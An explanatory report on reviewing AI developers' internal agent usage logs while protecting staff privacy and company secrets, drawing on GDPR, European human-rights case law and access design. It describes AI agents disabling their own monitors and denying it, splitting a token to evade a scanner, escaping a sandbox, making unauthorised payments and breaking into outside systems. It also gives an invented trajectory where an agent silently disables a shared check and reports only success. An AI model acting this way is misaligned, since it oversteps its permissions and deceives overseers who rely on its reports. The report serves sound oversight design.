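# How AI developers can review internal AI usage logs while protecting employees and company secrets

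## What internal AI logs contain and who wants to read them

An internal AI usage log is an AI developer's record of what its models did while working for its own staff. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use their own models, GPT and Claude, to write code, run experiments and search documents, and their systems store what happened in each session. Safety staff read these records to find cases where a model broke a rule, misled someone or did damage. The records also contain what employees typed, research that one team keeps from another, and sometimes customers' data, so reading them for safety exposes this information.

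Researchers call a company's use of its own models internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for systems available "exclusively for the developing organization", but it commonly also covers staff use of models that customers can buy. Stix and colleagues expected developers to run the most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them, because a company that automates the work of its own AI researchers has reason to keep the tool from its rivals. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared stronger than Mythos, the top model in its range, and that Anthropic did not plan to release it. Customers can't report faults in a model they never use, so any evidence of misbehavior would be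 in the company's own records.

Internal AI logs can cover a great deal of work. Anthropic stated in its August 2026 risk report, summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that Claude had written a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional access controls and monitoring. Much of this work runs with little supervision. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes staff giving Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, tasks that last hours or a whole day. Few people watch a day-long run, so the log may be the only full account of it.

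The software that does such a task is an agent, which is a model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Each action, such as opening a file or running a command, is a tool call. The stored record of one run is a trajectory, or transcript. It contains the person's instructions, the tool calls, their results and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text the model writes before it answers or acts. The chain of thought is useful evidence, but Anthropic warned in a September 2026 study of its own incidents that models do not put everything into it.

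### A trajectory, line by line

In an invented case, Ruth Feeney, an engineer at an AI company, asks a coding agent to fix a job that imports customer records into a database.

The record opens with the engineer's account name, the time, 23:40, and her instruction. She is asking for the third time for the import to be fixed, and she has to show it to her director on Thursday. Even without her name, these details would identify her, because few engineers had a demonstration that Thursday and her colleagues would recognise the way she complains.

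The model then writes two harmless sentences of chain of thought about where the fault probably lies. Next, it makes a tool call to open the job's settings file, and the result copies the whole file into the record, including the database password. Ruth never typed the password and may not know it is there.

The agent next searches the company's shared code for a working import routine. The search returns a file from a restricted team, whose work is closed to most colleagues, because somebody once left a copy in a shared folder. The file's comments describe an unreleased method for training models on less data, including the settings. The agent considers reusing part of the file and, in its chain of thought, summarises the method in different words. The log now contains the secret twice, and a search for the project's code names won't find the second version, which doesn't contain them.

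Logs of AI agents can pick up other people's data. For example, when an agent reruns a failed job to reproduce the error, the error message may print the customer record that caused it, including the customer's name, e-mail address and home address. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes test runs in which Claude broke into an outside firm's systems and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic held back most of the transcripts to protect the organisations concerned.

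A validation check now stops Ruth's job, and she types one more line: "Skip Gareth's check. He's been useless since they moved him to Osprey, and we need this before the March launch." Osprey is the restricted team's project.

In the chain of thought after this line, the agent notes that the check belongs to a shared library, that Ruth was asking about one job, and that switching the check off for everybody would be quicker. It then switches the check off for everybody. In its final message, it tells Ruth only that the import works.

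Safety staff are looking for that omitted step, which Ruth has no reason to suspect. To judge it, someone has to compare what the agent did with what she allowed, and she gave her permission in the same line where she insulted Gareth.

### What reading the logs has turned up

Real agents have done similar things during staff work. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two cases from internal coding jobs that OpenAI reported in October 2026. One agent had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, so it switched off alerts meant for the company's security team. The other removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it hadn't.

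A monitor is an AI model that reads trajectories and scores or flags them for people to look at. A reviewer is an employee authorised to read trajectories from other people's sessions. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes the usual division of labour. The monitor reads trajectories after the fact and flags those that look suspicious, and reviewers examine the flagged trajectories, judge them and decide what to do.

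Some incidents might never have come to light without a search of the logs. In July 2026 Anthropic went through 141,006 records of cybersecurity tests and found that Claude had broken into the live systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed. The search also missed a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic found only in August. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports a similar delay at OpenAI, which discovered in September that a model under test had made a payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it. In its chain of thought, the model justified the payment on the grounds that the money was "effectively abandoned".

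Those were tests, and test logs contain fewer of employees' words than Ruth's log does. Staff use has also exposed problems. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how limited internal use of an unreleased model revealed behaviour that tests had missed, after which OpenAI paused access. Companies also can't rely on agents to report their own mistakes. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found notes that the model had left for its later runs. One of them read "Be transparent only if asked," according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

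### Three interests in one record

Ruth's trajectory touches three interests, and the main difference between them is which audience could do harm.

Employee privacy is Ruth and Gareth's interest in who reads their words, or words about them. The danger comes from people they work with, such as a manager, a teammate or Gareth himself, whereas a stranger in another country could do little with Ruth's complaint. Gareth is in a worse position than Ruth because he took no part in the session and has no way to know that his name is in the log.

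Teams keep a project such as Osprey secret from colleagues who do not work on it, because each additional person who knows a method could leak it or take it to a rival. This secrecy may also keep safety information inside the team. Warnings can fail to get from one team to another even where no rule restricts sharing. According to OpenAI's account of the events behind its agents' July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, one internal team had seen agents using an improvised message board in late May, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July response.

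A company keeps secrets from rivals, attackers and the public, and these can include text that its own employees are free to read. Anthropic blacked out some commercially sensitive passages in the published version of its *Alignment Risk Update*, while its technical employees could see the full version. A leak to outsiders can be hard to undo. OpenAI's unreleased model caused one while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better training schedule and had been instructed to post its results only on the company's internal chat. Instead, it got around the restrictions of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it ran, and posted the schedule on the public code site GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the posting, but other entrants had already seen it and used the method in their own submissions. Because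 the model devised the schedule itself, its trajectory probably contained the method before any employee knew of it.

The customer's address in Ruth's log falls under outward secrecy, although the customer has the most to lose if it leaked. The password also falls under outward secrecy, but it would give any colleague who reads the log access to the database too.

Her line about Gareth affects all three interests. It insults a named colleague, reveals that he works on Osprey, and gives the month of a launch that the company has not announced. Replacing "Gareth" with a code leaves the project and the launch visible, and anyone who knows who moved to Osprey can still tell whom she meant. Masking "Osprey" leaves the insult intact. Keeping the log inside the company protects the launch date but not Gareth, since the people whose opinion matters to him all work there. Ruth and Gareth may well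 prefer an outside reviewer, but that person would learn the launch date. A reviewer from the Osprey team could safely read the project's name, but would be Gareth's new teammate.

### Who wants to read it

How much of this has to come into view depends on the reader.

| Reader | Question | Needs | Can usually do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Did the agent go beyond what its user allowed, and why? | The whole sequence, the chain of thought, the wording of the instructions | The user's name, the customer's identity |
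| Security team | What did the agent reach, and what must the company now lock or replace? | Exact systems, times, accounts and passwords at risk | Remarks about colleagues, the research method |
| Manager studying productivity | What do staff use agents for, and does it save time? | Counts by type of task | Any single trajectory |
| Outside investigator | Is the company's account of an incident correct and complete? | The original records, and enough others to check for gaps | Names and methods that have no bearing on the incident |

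The logs that safety researchers need are the hardest to trim. OpenAI describes a scanner that blocked one of its models from using an authentication token, a string that works much like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rebuilt the token while its program was running, so that the whole string never appeared in one place. Each step can look acceptable alone, and a reviewer has to see the whole sequence to recognize the evasion. A tool that removed everything resembling a password from that record might have removed part of the evidence.

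A security team can ignore Ruth's opinions, but it has to know which password leaked, from which file and through whose account, so that someone can change the password and check who has used it since.

The manager has the most power over Ruth and the least need to read what she wrote. A productivity study is meant to produce results like Anthropic's statement about how much of its code Claude writes, which names nobody. The raw trajectory would show the manager that Ruth was still working at 23:40, had asked three times for the same repair and had a low opinion of Gareth.

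Outside investigators have reason to ask for transcripts from outside the incident, because if the company picks the transcripts, investigators cannot tell what it left out. Anthropic's agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore also covers transcripts from beyond the period of the break-ins, as Anthropic reported in September 2026.

### The example company

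Suppose Ruth's employer logs 50,000 trajectories a week, 47,000 from ordinary teams and 3,000 from the restricted team that works on Osprey. Ruth's run is among the 47,000 but contains a copy of the restricted team's method, so closing that team's own logs would not protect the copy in hers.

Reading every trajectory at ten minutes each would take more than 8,300 hours a week, or about 208 full-time reviewers. Nearly everything they read would be harmless. Anthropic found its Mythos 5.1 model getting around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions (single model outputs) from internal use. Reading the restricted team's trajectories alone would take 500 hours a week, or twelve to thirteen full-time reviewers, who would each have to learn about Osprey.

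## Setting the purpose of a review and the legal limits on reading employees' logs

Since its staff could never read every trajectory, the example company plans to have a monitor scan them all and pass the suspicious ones to reviewers. Before building the scan, the company has to write down its purpose. The written purpose determines who may open a record and what can happen to the people in it. Under European data-protection law, each later use of the records is also judged against the purpose the company declared when it collected them.

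### Judging models and judging staff

A safety reviewer would treat Ruth's line about Gareth's check as a witness's account and use it to change the model or its permissions. Her director would treat it as evidence that she was cutting a corner and insulting a colleague, and could give her a poor appraisal. Someone facing an appraisal should hear the complaint and have a chance to answer it, but a safety review has no step for that.

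The log is weak evidence about her in any case, because it lists the damage under her account name even though the agent did it. Counting flagged sessions per employee would mislead in the same way. An engineer who runs forty agents a day, or whose job is to test security tools, will collect more flags than a reckless colleague who runs two.

Staff also change what goes into the logs when they expect managers to use them. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Query counts bunched at the threshold, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work. When the company lowered the target to 100, query volume fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Sales staff then sold 7% more a month. The study measured the effect of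 a usage target, so it is only indirect evidence about safety reviews. But if Ruth thought her director would read the session, she might use a personal account or leave out the remark telling the agent what it could skip, and a reviewer would lose that evidence.

A review of models will sometimes uncover wrongdoing by a person. Suppose Ruth had told the agent to switch the check off for everybody and hide the change. The model would have done so, and the finding would be about her. The company needs a narrow rule for such cases before the first one arises. The UK's data-protection regulator has long drawn the line at activity that no employer could reasonably ignore. Using an agent to steal customer records would cross that line, but insulting Gareth in a prompt would not.

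### How records drift to other uses

The purpose of a review can drift without a decision by company leaders. For example, an employee adds up each person's sessions from the logs, the totals go on a dashboard, and managers look at it.

Amazon went through most of these steps in 2026. It wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, and The Decoder reported that it began to track AI consumption on internal leaderboards. Officially, the figures did not count in performance reviews, but such an assurance is hard to believe while managers can see the figures. Fortune (2026) reported that employees worried managers were watching them anyway. One employee told 404 Media about cheating to climb the ranking after management complained that AI use was too low. Amazon took the leaderboards down after the press reported that staff were automating needless tasks to improve their position.

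An employee at Meta built a similar ranking, "Claudeonomics", which the company closed within days because its figures had leaked, according to People Matters' *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track employees, then shuts it down*. A more serious case at Meta was the Model Capability Initiative, which from April 2026 recorded the keystrokes and mouse movements of most US employees, and occasionally the contents of their screens. Its declared purpose was to teach AI models how people use computers. The data was not meant for assessing individuals, according to IBTimes UK's *Big Privacy Fail at Meta*. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, partly because it could capture passwords and immigration documents.

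Meta halted its employee mouse-tracking programme on 22 June because anyone in the company could read the collected data, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* lists full prompts, private conversations and "people & performance data" among the exposed records. Meta said it had no indication that employees had accessed the data improperly. The programme's stated purpose had not changed, but while the databases were open, any manager could have looked up a subordinate.

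Other employers have openly tied usage records to employees' careers. Accenture began collecting some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools in February 2026. The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026) describes an internal e-mail telling staff that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of AI. JPMorgan's systems sort its engineers into "light" and "heavy" users, and the labels may influence their reviews, according to AI News' *JPMorgan begins tracking how employees use AI at work* (2026). The bank also monitors junior bankers' keystrokes and video calls, as Fortune (2026) reported. It gives employee wellbeing as the reason, but records that identify overworked staff would also identify those who work the fewest hours.

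Companies also search such records to investigate individuals. HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach* reports that KPMG Australia brought in monitoring tools in 2024 to catch staff misusing AI, and that they had found 28 cases in the financial year the article covers. The firm fined a partner who had uploaded a training manual to an AI tool to answer an exam question. OpenAI's leak hunts are closer to the example company's situation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team gives news stories about the company to a custom ChatGPT, which searches internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email and suggests who had access to the leaked facts. It is unclear whether the method has caught anyone. None of these cases began as a safety review, but a monitor that can check sessions for a misbehaving agent could be prompted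 to look for disloyal employees instead.

Even if a company uses its logs only for their stated purpose, a court can order it to release them for another. The US law firm Wilentz, in *Is Your AI Chat History Discoverable?* (2026), advises employers who expect a lawsuit to preserve AI prompts, outputs and activity logs, since the other side can demand them. Blakes, a Canadian law firm, describes a Delaware case in which a chief executive had used a chatbot to plan how to avoid paying the former owners of a subsidiary, and the court treated the chat logs as evidence of bad faith. Laws on reporting AI incidents to governments may also force disclosure. A company therefore can't honestly promise in its purpose statement that no outsider will see the logs.

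### May the company read the logs?

Suppose the example company has offices in Dublin, Berlin, London, New York and San Francisco, and Ruth works in Dublin. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers her log. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal grounds for handling personal data, and an employer needs at least one. The ground that best fits a safety scan is legitimate interests. The company has to identify a genuine interest, show that it needs this data to pursue it, and weigh the interest against the effect on staff. Any AI developer can make a good argument that its interest is genuine by citing the OpenAI agents that switched off security alerts. Whether it needs the data and whether the effect on staff is acceptable depend on how it builds the scan. A system in which a few reviewers open flagged sessions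 is much easier to defend than one that lets every team leader search the logs.

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", may not reuse it in a way incompatible with them, and may hold no more of it than the purpose requires. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging whether a new use is compatible, including how closely the purposes are linked, the company's relationship with the people concerned and the possible consequences for them. Using flagged sessions to improve the monitor would probably be compatible, but using them in appraisals probably wouldn't, because staff depend on the employer and could lose pay or their jobs.

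Changing the purpose of a review can also change the software's legal status. The EU's AI Act classes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk, which brings extra duties. A monitor used to evaluate AI models could fall into that class once managers use it to evaluate employees.

California's consumer privacy law has covered employees since 2023 and is the nearest American equivalent. It requires a company's use of personal data to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the disclosed purpose or a compatible one. Since January 2026, regulations have also required a company to assess the risks before it uses automated processing to infer employees' performance from systematic observation. From January 2027, further rules apply to employers that let software replace human judgement in decisions such as promotion or dismissal. New York's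 monitoring law deals with notice and has no comparable limit on purpose.

#### Why consent is a weak ground in Europe

Employee consent is probably not a reliable alternative to weighing interests. Under the GDPR, consent counts only if a person can refuse without suffering for it and can withdraw it at any time. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, considers freely given consent unlikely in most employment relationships because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. The UK regulator also warns employers against relying on consent.

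Consent would work badly for the scan even if employees gave it freely. Each refusal would leave some logs unscanned, and opting out wouldn't make a user's agent any less likely to misbehave. Ruth also couldn't consent on Gareth's behalf. If the company relies on legitimate interests instead, staff still have some protection, because Article 21 lets them object and the company must then show compelling reasons to continue.

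#### Why the law applies when only a machine reads

Under the GDPR, an employer can be processing an employee's personal data before any person opens the log. The regulation defines processing as any operation on personal data, "whether or not by automated means", including storing and consulting it. A system that stores an employee's session is therefore processing that employee's data, and so is an automated monitor that reads it.

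The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view of storage in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), a case about police retention of DNA and fingerprints. It held that keeping information about someone's private life interferes with that life, regardless of how the information is later used. A monitor also creates new information by attaching a score to Ruth's account, and a wrong score can lead a reviewer to open her session.

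Having a machine read the logs first helps the company's case when its interests are weighed against Ruth's, because fewer colleagues see her words. The GDPR still applies to the scan, because it excludes only data that no longer identifies anyone, and text as specific as Ruth's seldom meets that standard.

#### "It's the company's laptop"

The employer has a strong argument for reading the logs. The company owns the laptop, pays for the model and gave Ruth the account for work. She was giving instructions to a tool and could have complained about Gareth somewhere else. An agent with access to customer databases is more like factory machinery than a private letter, and few people would want a factory to leave a machine's fault log unread because an operator had scribbled in it. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when a Meta employee asked about opting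 out of keystroke recording, the company's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, answered, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop". US courts have generally sided with employers whose written policies warned staff to expect no privacy on company systems.

European judges have rejected the strong form of this argument. A Romanian company told Bogdan Bărbulescu to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers, and banned personal use of its equipment. It recorded the account from 5 to 13 July 2007, found messages to his fiancée and brother, some of them intimate, and dismissed him. The case went to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, including the UK. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the court's Grand Chamber held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace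 to zero". The French government had argued for narrower protection. French courts presume that anything on an employer's equipment is professional unless the employee has clearly marked it as personal.

The ruling leaves employers considerable latitude. The judges called a reasonable expectation of privacy a significant factor, though not necessarily a conclusive one, so a clear warning reduces the privacy Ruth can expect but does not eliminate it. Her instructions to an agent are also less certain to count as "correspondence", because no person receives them. But the judgment protects e-mails sent from work and information drawn from a person's internet use, and a remark about a colleague's failings is at least as personal as a list of websites.

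The suggestion that Ruth could have typed less is weak where AI use is compulsory. Microsoft has made it mandatory for developers and a core measure in appraisals, according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026). The machinery comparison justifies scanning what the agents do, but it is a much weaker reason to let any colleague browse what people typed.

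### What must staff be told?

Article 13 of the GDPR requires the company to tell staff, by the time it collects their data, why it is collecting it, the legal basis for doing so, who will receive the data and how long the company will keep it. If the company later wants to use the data for another purpose, it must tell them first. The notice should also explain that one employee's session may mention other people.

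A general warning is not enough in Europe. Notice must come in advance and be clear about the nature of the monitoring, according to the European Court of Human Rights' (2020) Q&A on the Bărbulescu judgment. Council of Europe's *Monitoring an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach* points out that the Romanian courts had failed to establish whether Bărbulescu received such notice. He apparently never learned that his employer might read the contents of his messages.

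The Court has since allowed an exception in *López Ribalta v. Spain* (2019). A supermarket had filmed its cashiers with hidden cameras, and the Court found no violation because the manager had reasonable grounds to suspect serious theft. An AI company scanning everybody's sessions has no such suspicion of any particular employee. The UK regulator's 2023 guidance on monitoring workers reserves covert monitoring for exceptional circumstances. In June 2025, Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which rewrote the UK rules on reusing data, and the regulator then put its guidance under review.

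In New York, an employer that monitors staff e-mail or internet use must give new employees written notice, have them acknowledge it and post the notice where staff can see it. The maximum penalty is $500 for a first offence and $3,000 from the third onward. The law exempts automated processes that manage the volume or type of traffic, do not target a particular person and serve only to maintain or protect the computer system. A scan alone might fit this exemption, but the exemption becomes harder to claim once reviewers open named employees' sessions. California requires notice, at or before collection, of why the data is collected and how long it will be kept.

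One notice that met the European standard and collected the acknowledgements New York requires would be simpler than five separate notices, and it would give staff in San Francisco the same information as their colleagues in Dublin.

### Who must be consulted?

In Germany, a works council, which employees elect to represent them at their workplace, can stop an employer from introducing log-monitoring tools on its own authority. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance" of employees. If the two sides fail to agree, a conciliation committee decides.

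German labour courts interpret "designed" to mean capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A company that intends to judge only models therefore still needs the works council's agreement, because its logs record account names and times. The works council's right has limits. In 2024, a works council asked the Hamburg labour court to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The court refused, partly because the employer could not see what the accounts recorded. The example company stores every session itself, so it could not rely on that ruling.

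The resulting agreement can also act as data-protection law. Article 88 of the GDPR lets countries and collective agreements set more specific rules for employees' data, if those rules protect dignity and cover matters such as workplace monitoring. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in December 2024 that employers and works councils can't use Article 88 to agree on less protection than the GDPR generally requires. That case began when a German company tested the personnel software Workday with more employee data than its works agreement allowed. In 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200 for his loss of control over the data. A scan of everyone's sessions could lead to many claims of this size.

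In the EU, Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data-protection impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk for people. European regulators cite systematic monitoring of employees' workstations and internet activity as an example. The company must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary, and list the risks and the measures it will take against them. It must also consult its data-protection officer, if it has one, and seek the views of staff or their representatives where appropriate. UK guidance likewise tells employers to seek workers' views unless they have a good reason not to. Neither New York's notice law nor California's privacy law requires consultation, but US employers with unionized staff generally have to bargain over new surveillance that could lead to discipline.

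The GDPR and the AI Act may both change, so the impact assessment should record which version of each law the company relied on. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would, among other things, give the GDPR an explicit legitimate-interests rule for developing and operating AI and postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

### The scan under the Bărbulescu tests

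Paragraph 121 of the judgment lists what national courts should examine when an employer monitors communications, and Ropes & Gray's *The European Court of Human Rights sets out criteria for lawful monitoring* (2017) reproduces the list. The judgment binds states, but the courts that would hear Ruth's complaint have to take it into account. The company's plan covers every session, including the restricted team's, whose members have the same rights as everyone else.

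| Test | The plan would pass if | The plan would fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Staff learn before the first scan that a model reads every session and that a person may read some in full | The staff handbook mentions only that the company may monitor its systems |
| Extent and intrusion | The scan covers work agents only, and few reviewers see the results | The scan spreads to chat and e-mail, or managers can open results |
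| Reasons for reading content | The company points to incidents in which agents evaded controls | The company hopes to find something useful |
| Less intrusive means | The company tried reading less and recorded what it missed | Nobody considered an alternative |
| Consequences for the employee | Findings lead to changes in models and permissions | Ruth's working hours or her remark about Gareth reach her director |
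| Safeguards | A reviewer needs a recorded reason to open a session, and staff can complain | A reviewer can search by employee's name |

The plan compares worst with the Romanian case in the extent of its monitoring. Bărbulescu's employer recorded one man for nine days, while the example company would scan everyone with no end date. The company could set a review date, say after six months, and stop the scan if it had found nothing that simpler checks would have missed.

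The company will have most trouble with the requirement to consider less intrusive means. The judges held that monitoring the content of communications needs a stronger justification than monitoring their flow, such as who wrote to whom and when. A similar approach for agents would be to scan only the tool calls and leave out what the user typed. This would probably catch an agent that broke into another system, but it might well miss Ruth's agent, because switching off a check is an ordinary action that an engineer may have requested, and only her instruction shows that she hadn't. The company could reasonably argue that its monitor needs the full text while its reviewers need it only for flagged sessions. A court would have more reason to accept this argument if the company had tested the narrower scan first and kept the results.

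### A model purpose statement

> The company scans records of AI agent sessions to find cases where a model exceeded its instructions, misled its user or caused damage, and to correct the model and its safeguards. A monitoring model reads every session, and authorised reviewers open one only if the monitor flags it or it is randomly selected. The company does not use these records, or counts drawn from them, to assess, rank or discipline staff, and managers may not request them. If a reviewer finds evidence of a serious offence, or a court or regulator demands a record, the legal department decides what to disclose and tells the employees concerned unless the law forbids it.

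The statement rules out counts as well as transcripts because the leaderboards at Amazon and Meta contained only totals. The manager's productivity study from the earlier table would need its own statement and impact assessment, even if it reported only group figures. Lawyers may want to end the first sentence with "and other legitimate business purposes". That phrase would again allow Ruth's director to use the logs, and it would make the purpose too broad to be "specified" in the sense of Article 5.

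## Deciding what is stored and who may open it

The example company has promised its staff that a monitor will read every session and that reviewers will open only the flagged or randomly selected ones. To keep that promise, it has to decide which tools keep records, how to label the records, how long to hold them and who has which rights over them. It can't investigate an incident if it stores too little, and if it gives too many people access, an employee will sooner or later read what a colleague wrote about them.

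### Which tools keep records

Logging should start with the tools that can do damage: coding agents, agents that run unattended, and any script that gives a model access to other software. A chat assistant without tools couldn't have switched off Gareth's check, and its records probably contain more private conversation, so the company can reasonably store less of them. The company can also store sessions without scanning them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's August 2026 statement that it leaves some non-coding use out of its automated monitoring but still logs most of that use.

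The most dependable method is to send every model call through one gateway, a company server that writes the record before it returns the answer. If each tool keeps its own log, a new tool may have none. Anthropic (2025) described this problem in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, noting that staff who try out new agent designs often give them more powers and less monitoring than the standard coding tool has. Anthropic estimated that a monitoring add-on that needed only a trivial code change could cut the risks it was studying by as much as half.

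Some employees will ask to be left out. During the pilot report's period, Anthropic's monitor ran for more than 90% of employees and checked 10% of the code edits and commands that its coding agent, Claude Code, wrote for them. A "fairly small minority" had opted out, some because they handled user data that needed privacy protections the monitor could not yet provide. That is a good reason, but opting out leaves the sessions in which an agent handles outsiders' data unmonitored. The example company could instead let these employees opt out of having people read their logs, while still keeping the logs and running the monitor where the data is already stored. Each opt-out should have a named approver and an end date.

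*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on that report, describes an incident that shows the risk of leaving a user unlogged. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and the monitor didn't cover those either. One sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm it. A gateway could close this gap by applying the parent agent's logging to every sub-agent and refusing calls that arrive without a label.

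A wrong setting can leave a much larger gap in the logs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure on the platforms where outside contractors chat with Claude to give feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, a flag meant only for internal use turned off the filters that block help with biological weapons. It also turned off the logging of anything those filters would have caught, so this material "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Roughly 50,000 people had access.

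The conversations themselves were still stored, so Anthropic could have Claude Sonnet 5 reread every human turn. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate tests, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. At the example company, the logging switch should be separate from every other setting, and turning it off should require two people and alert a third.

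In mid-August, Anthropic's monitoring still missed some employees and some use on clusters with very sensitive resources. On 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It also aims to have centralised records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". AI models would search those records for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". Under its purpose statement, the example company can't search for disloyal employees. A company that also wants to do that should declare it as a separate purpose and use different reviewers for it.

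Heavy logging may also drive staff to tools their employer can't monitor. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, warned in the company's *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026) that refusing requests for AI tools leads to unapproved use with "zero telemetry", meaning no records. His warning concerned banned tools, but an engineer who objects to having their logs reviewed could also turn to unapproved ones.

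### Labelling a session that touches several projects

Each record needs a label for the team and a label for its sensitivity, such as ordinary, customer data or restricted. Software should set both. Ruth could not have marked her session as restricted, because she didn't know that the agent's search had returned an Osprey file.

When an agent reads a file, the gateway usually looks up who may open that file and applies the same limit to the copy in the log. This works well for a session that stays within one project, because anyone who can read the log could already read the files. But it protects only the files. Everyone on the import project could still read Ruth's complaint, so a reader should also need a reviewer's authorisation.

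Inheritance stops working when one session involves several projects. Suppose 12 people can open the import job's settings, 30 can open the customer database and 25 can open Osprey's files. If a reader needs all three permissions, there may be nobody who can open the session, including Ruth, whose session it was. If any one permission is enough, all 30 people with access to the customer database can read Osprey's training method.

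Splitting the record by step would not fully solve this. The gateway could hide the Osprey file and show the rest, but the agent went on to summarise the method in its own words, and no file permission covers that summary. A cautious rule would therefore restrict every step after the agent opened the file. Security engineers call this a high-water mark, because the restriction level can rise but never fall. Opening one restricted file in the first hour of a day-long run would close almost the whole record. In Ruth's session, the agent switched off the check after it had read the Osprey file, so the rule would hide the step that reviewers most need to see.

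An agent can also reach material that its user isn't allowed to open. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The log may then contain that material, so the user's permissions are a poor guide to who should be allowed to read it.

File permissions can also change after a file is copied into the log. The Osprey file was in an open folder when the agent found it, so a label fixed at that moment would let any colleague read the copy, even if the original were later restricted. The gateway should look up the file's current permissions each time someone asks to read the copy, and treat a deleted file as restricted.

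The company could apply the high-water mark to mixed sessions and have a person relax it when the monitor flags one. Someone cleared for Osprey would read the later steps and release those that do not contain the method, and a central reviewer would then judge what the agent did. Each session takes two people's time, so this suits flagged records but would be too slow for browsing.

### How long to keep the records

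Agents' misbehaviour can take months to discover. Anthropic found a January break-in only in August, and OpenAI found a June payment in September. A 30-day retention limit would have deleted both records before then. Anthropic's review of the contractor chats went back eleven months.

Long retention also has drawbacks. Every extra week adds 50,000 records of what staff typed, data-protection law forbids keeping them longer than the purpose requires, and a court can demand whatever still exists. Anthropic faces a similar conflict over customers' data. It offers many customers "zero data retention", but Anthropic's *Previous goals* explained that offering this to everyone would greatly hamper its detection of misuse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company is now moving towards 30-day retention on its most capable models, because some attacks become visible only across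 many requests.

The example company could keep full records available for review for 13 weeks (650,000 trajectories). It would then move them to a sealed archive for the rest of the year, which would hold another 1.95 million. Only the monitor could read the archive, and only after two people approved a new scan. When safety staff learned of a new kind of misbehaviour, they could search a year of sessions without anyone browsing them. The company would keep a flagged session until it closed the case, and would suspend deletion while a lawsuit was pending.

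### Who holds which right

| Role | May read | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session's owner | Their own sessions, except restricted material they could not open themselves | Explain what they had allowed, or complain about a review | Edit or delete the record |
| Reviewer from the same team | Flagged or randomly selected sessions of that team, where the company has appointed such a reviewer | Judge the session and release steps that contain no secrets | Review their own sessions, or report to the team's director on colleagues |
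| Central reviewer | Flagged or randomly selected sessions from ordinary teams, with codes in place of account names | Record a finding and request more access | Search by name or copy text out |
| Administrator | Storage settings and file sizes | Carry out approved changes and scheduled deletions | Read sessions, approve their own access or alter the access log |
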